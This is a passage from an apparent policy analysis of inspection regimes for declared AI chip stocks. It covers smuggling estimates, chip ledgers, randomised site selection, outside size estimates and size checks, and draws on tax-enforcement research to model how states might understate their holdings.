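Storage is a harder problem, as Nvidia found when it audited Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer, in late 2025. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. The audit found about 86,000. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but did not say how many chips were in them. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

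Import records showed a gap of more than a third in this case, but a year later it still isn't clear from them where the chips were. On December 5, 2026, Chris McGuire wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the number of diverted chips was still unknown.

In the example state, the lottery should therefore cover warehouses too. If the state registers a false warehouse with 150,000 accelerators and declares 50,000 at the violating site, the warehouse has a 0.60 probability of being selected, and the probability that inspectors visit at least one of the two is 0.68. If the state divided the imaginary stock among many small warehouses, the probability of visiting the violating site or at least one false warehouse would fall towards 0.56. Replicas are also easiest to pass off in warehouses, so the parties might want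 to have every warehouse inspected, even though this leaves fewer visits for data centers.

Chips that never entered the ledger are the most serious gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. The estimate combines indictments and press reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains with reports on the market where dealers resell them in China. Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's median assumption is that about a quarter of diverted computing power has come to light. The newsletter ChinaTalk, building on CNAS's work, had earlier estimated 452,000.

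Production figures give a rougher limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips ever produced to the company that owns them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A ledger missing only those chips, about 5% of production, could still be badly wrong for one country. If a third of the example state's accelerators were smuggled, it would have 500,000 more than the 1,000,000 in the ledger, and its declarations could still add up to the ledger's total.

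Comparing several records can expose some of these chips. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference doesn't prove that the servers contained restricted chips or indicate where they are now.

### Using outside estimates of size

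Estimates from satellite images and power records can limit an understatement even if the ledger is incomplete. Inspectors would count each site at its declared size or at 70% of an outside estimate, whichever is larger.

If the estimate for the violating site is correct, inspectors count it as at least 140,000 accelerators, whatever the state declares. The site's selection probability can't fall below 4 × 140,000 / 940,000 = 0.60. The extra penalty needed to deter understatement is then only 0.34 times (*B* + *F*).

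The discount protects honest states from errors of up to about a factor of 1.4, the usual margin of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power. If an estimate is too high by that factor, 70% of it is slightly below the site's true size, so the rule leaves an honest declaration unchanged. If the estimate is too low by that factor, the state can get the violating site counted as 100,000 accelerators. The selection probability is then 0.44 and the required penalty is 0.8 times (*B* + *F*), which is still much better than under the plain lottery.

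The rule requires almost no extra visits, but it makes the parties argue about estimates. A rival could exaggerate the size of a sensitive site it wanted to see inside. If inspectors accepted an estimate of 300,000 for a site with 75,000, the site's selection probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.74. The parties would need to agree on how to estimate size and who does it. They would also need to let a state correct a bad estimate by inviting inspectors to read the site's power meters.

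Outside estimates are also poor at identifying the type of chip. In the earlier comparison of two 163 MW sites, the one with Rubin GPUs had three times the computing capacity of the one with GB200s. A state with Rubin GPUs could declare GB200s and still match the outside estimate of electrical power exactly. Ordinary servers also draw power, so an outside estimate can overstate a site's AI computing capacity. Scher and colleagues' draft would help with this by having states try to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated computer hardware.

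A state may also disguise a site's cooling or power supply. *How to Catch a GPU* says that active concealment makes detection harder, but that a facility with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. The rule should therefore work best for the largest sites, where a state gains the most from understating size.

### Cheap checks of declared size

Inspectors could also check declared sizes separately from their full visits, for example by reading power meters or counting racks over a video link. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) studies a tax authority with a similar choice.

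In their model, each firm reports its profit and other data, such as its turnover or payroll. The authority uses the other data to sort firms into classes and decides how strictly to audit profits in each class. It can carry out an expensive profit audit or a cheaper check of the other data, and if that check finds a mismatch, it audits the firm's profit as well. The authority announces its policy before firms choose what to report.

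Within a class, the authority audits some of the reports below a cutoff, often enough that firms don't gain by underreporting. Firms with profits above the cutoff report exactly the cutoff. If the cutoffs differ between classes, a firm in a strict class can gain by claiming to belong to a lenient class and reporting the lower profit that is safe from audit there. To prevent this, the authority must give every report below the highest cutoff some chance of a profit audit or a data check. Hämäläinen and colleagues call this highest cutoff the verification frontier.

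They calibrated the model to compare the tax gap, meaning the tax that firms evade, under four policies.

| How the authority uses the reported data | Tax gap |
|---|---|
| Firms always report it truthfully | 0.140 |
| Firms may lie, and the authority checks it optimally | 0.148 |
| The authority ignores it | 0.151 |
| The authority relies on it without checking | 0.186 |

Relying on unchecked data is worse than ignoring it, because every firm claims to be in the most leniently audited class. Similarly, in the example state, a lottery based on unchecked sizes can do worse than the 0.20 that equal-chance selection achieves.

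Even with optimal checks, using the data brings only a small benefit. The need to check the data removes about two-thirds of the value that truthful data would have had, although a data check costs only 3% as much as a profit audit in this calibration. In another example, where a data check costs 95% as much as an audit, the authority does best to ignore the data.

The idea of a frontier carries over to the lottery. To remove the gain from understatement without any extra penalty, inspectors must make every smaller declaration at least as risky for a violating site as the truth, which carries a 0.80 chance of exposure. If a failed size check always leads to a full visit, a site with selection probability π_i needs a size check with probability

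1 − 0.20 / (1 − π_i)

This comes to 0.71 for a site that declares 75,000 accelerators, 0.77 for one that declares 30,000 and 0.79 for one that declares 15,000. Inspectors would make about 14 size checks a year, mostly at sites that declare a small size, because any of them could be a large site that has understated its size. If each check cost 3% as much as a full visit, all 14 would cost less than half a visit. If each cost a quarter as much as a visit, they would use almost the entire budget.

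### Which checks would work

A size check must be able to find surplus accelerators, and several of the cheapest proposals can't. One of these is ping-based location verification, in which a chip exchanges signed messages with servers at known places and the delay shows roughly how far away the chip is. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, whose team at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology simulated more than 10 million scenarios. In those simulations, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

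That comparison concerns chips that have left their registered location. Pings go only to listed chips, so they can't reveal an unlisted chip beside a listed one. A ledger makes pings much more useful against understatement, because the violating site's undeclared accelerators must then be listed at some other site. If the state lists 150,000 of them elsewhere, 15% of all its chips would answer from the wrong place, and pinging 15 chips at random would have a 91% chance of reaching at least one of them. This works only if the two sites are far enough apart for the ping delays to differ. Pings also don't reach chips in boxes, and Avellar and Grunewald describe ways to falsify the delays, such as sending the signals on a detour.

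Asking a state to send in random chips helps less here. Receiving a chip proves that it exists and was probably in the country, but the state could take it from the violating site and mail it from the site where it should have been.

Video inspections can show the racks and so could reveal more of them than were declared, but the footage can be faked. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving the camera holder unpredictable instructions and cryptographically signing the footage, but they still warn about AI-generated video. Feldgoise's team judged that only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. A short physical visit to read meters and count racks is therefore a safer way to check size, although it costs more and states may object to it almost as much as to a full inspection.

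### What firms did when confronted with outside data

Checking declarations against outside figures doesn't always make them honest. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent to firms in 2011 and 2012, asking them to file corrected returns. The authority had found more revenue in records from the firms' customers, banks and customs than the firms had reported.

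Only 10–20% of the firms that received a notice filed a correction. When the notice stated the tax authority's figure for a firm's revenue, 36% of the firms that filed a correction matched that figure exactly, and firms that adjusted their revenue raised it by 93 cents per dollar of discrepancy. When the notice didn't give a figure, they raised it by only 36 cents. But for each dollar of added revenue, firms also added 96 cents of costs, so they owed hardly any more tax. They tended to choose costs that were hard to verify, most often "Other Administrative Costs". The notices concerned past years, so the firms could change only what they reported, not what they had sold or spent.

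A state confronted with an outside estimate could likewise correct the number of accelerators at the violating site to 200,000 but declare them as an older model. Suppose all the accelerators in the example state are GB200 GPUs and inspectors measure size in H100-equivalents. If the state declares the violating site's GPUs as H100s, the site's selection probability is 0.36, compared with 0.80 if it declares them accurately. The state could also reclassify some of the chips as stored or broken.

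Inspectors should therefore check the chips' model as well as their number, and they should be careful about revealing their estimates. Under the 70% rule, a state that knows the estimate is 200,000 gains nothing by declaring less than 140,000, so it might declare exactly 140,000. If it has to guess the estimate, it risks declaring too little, which would increase the discrepancy without further reducing visits. But keeping estimates secret would conflict with letting states challenge them. One compromise is to publish the method before the draw and the estimates after the last visit of the round.

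Few firms in Ecuador responded to the tax authority's notices, and the authority had limited legal power to pursue those that ignored them. An inspectorate that can only ask a state for an explanation would have the same problem, so a large discrepancy should automatically lead to a visit.

### Combining the rules

The table compares the rules when the state chooses the false declaration that gives the lowest chance of exposure. It assumes that outside estimates are correct, the ledger is complete, follow-up visits are immediate, and there are no false warehouses. The size checks cover ten of the 20 sites each year, chosen with equal probability, and always reveal a false size. Inspectors select each site for inspection independently of the others.

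| Rule, with four full visits a year | Exposure with true size | Exposure with best false declaration | Extra penalty needed, as a multiple of *B* + *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size-proportional selection alone | 0.80 | 0 | no penalty is enough |
| Half the visits reserved | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Outside estimates | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| Outside estimates, a quarter of visits reserved | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
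| Ledger | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Ledger and outside estimates | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Outside estimates and size checks | 0.80 | 0.80 | less than 0.01 |
| Ledger and size checks | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 |

Reserving full visits is the least effective way to deter understatement. Ten equal-chance size checks give every registered site a 0.50 chance of being checked, while two reserved visits give each site only a 0.10 chance of being visited. If a size check costs a twentieth as much as a full visit, the ten checks together would cost half as much as one visit. Reserved visits are still useful against violations at small sites whose size was declared honestly, because a size check wouldn't reveal those violations. Reserving one visit in four raises the smallest sites' selection probability from 0.06 to about 0.10.

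When inspectors use both a ledger and size checks, a state is more likely to be exposed if it makes a false declaration than if it tells the truth, because it has to falsify the declarations of at least two sites and inspectors can catch the lie at any of them. This is true only if the ledger is complete. If the violating site's accelerators were smuggled, they aren't in the ledger, so the state doesn't have to list them at another site. Outside estimates can then replace the ledger, and together with size checks they keep the chance of exposure at 0.80. If the outside estimate also fails, size checks alone still give a 0.50 chance.

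Inspectors can also use the ledger and outside estimates to find a contradiction before anyone visits. A state that moves 60,000 accelerators on paper to a site that holds 15,000 has to declare 75,000 there, five times as many as the building's cooling and power supply suggest. Grunewald gives a real example from the Super Micro case, in which the servers that a Bangkok firm reportedly received would have needed more than 100 MW of data center capacity, in a country that has only a few hundred MW.

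The parties could start with the ledger and the 70% rule, since both rely mainly on information from outside the sites, and add size checks as states accept them. Until then, the ledger and outside estimates leave a gap between 0.69 and 0.80, which an extra penalty of about a sixth of (*B* + *F*) would close. Suspending new chip deliveries might be a large enough penalty if the state still expected to need more chips.
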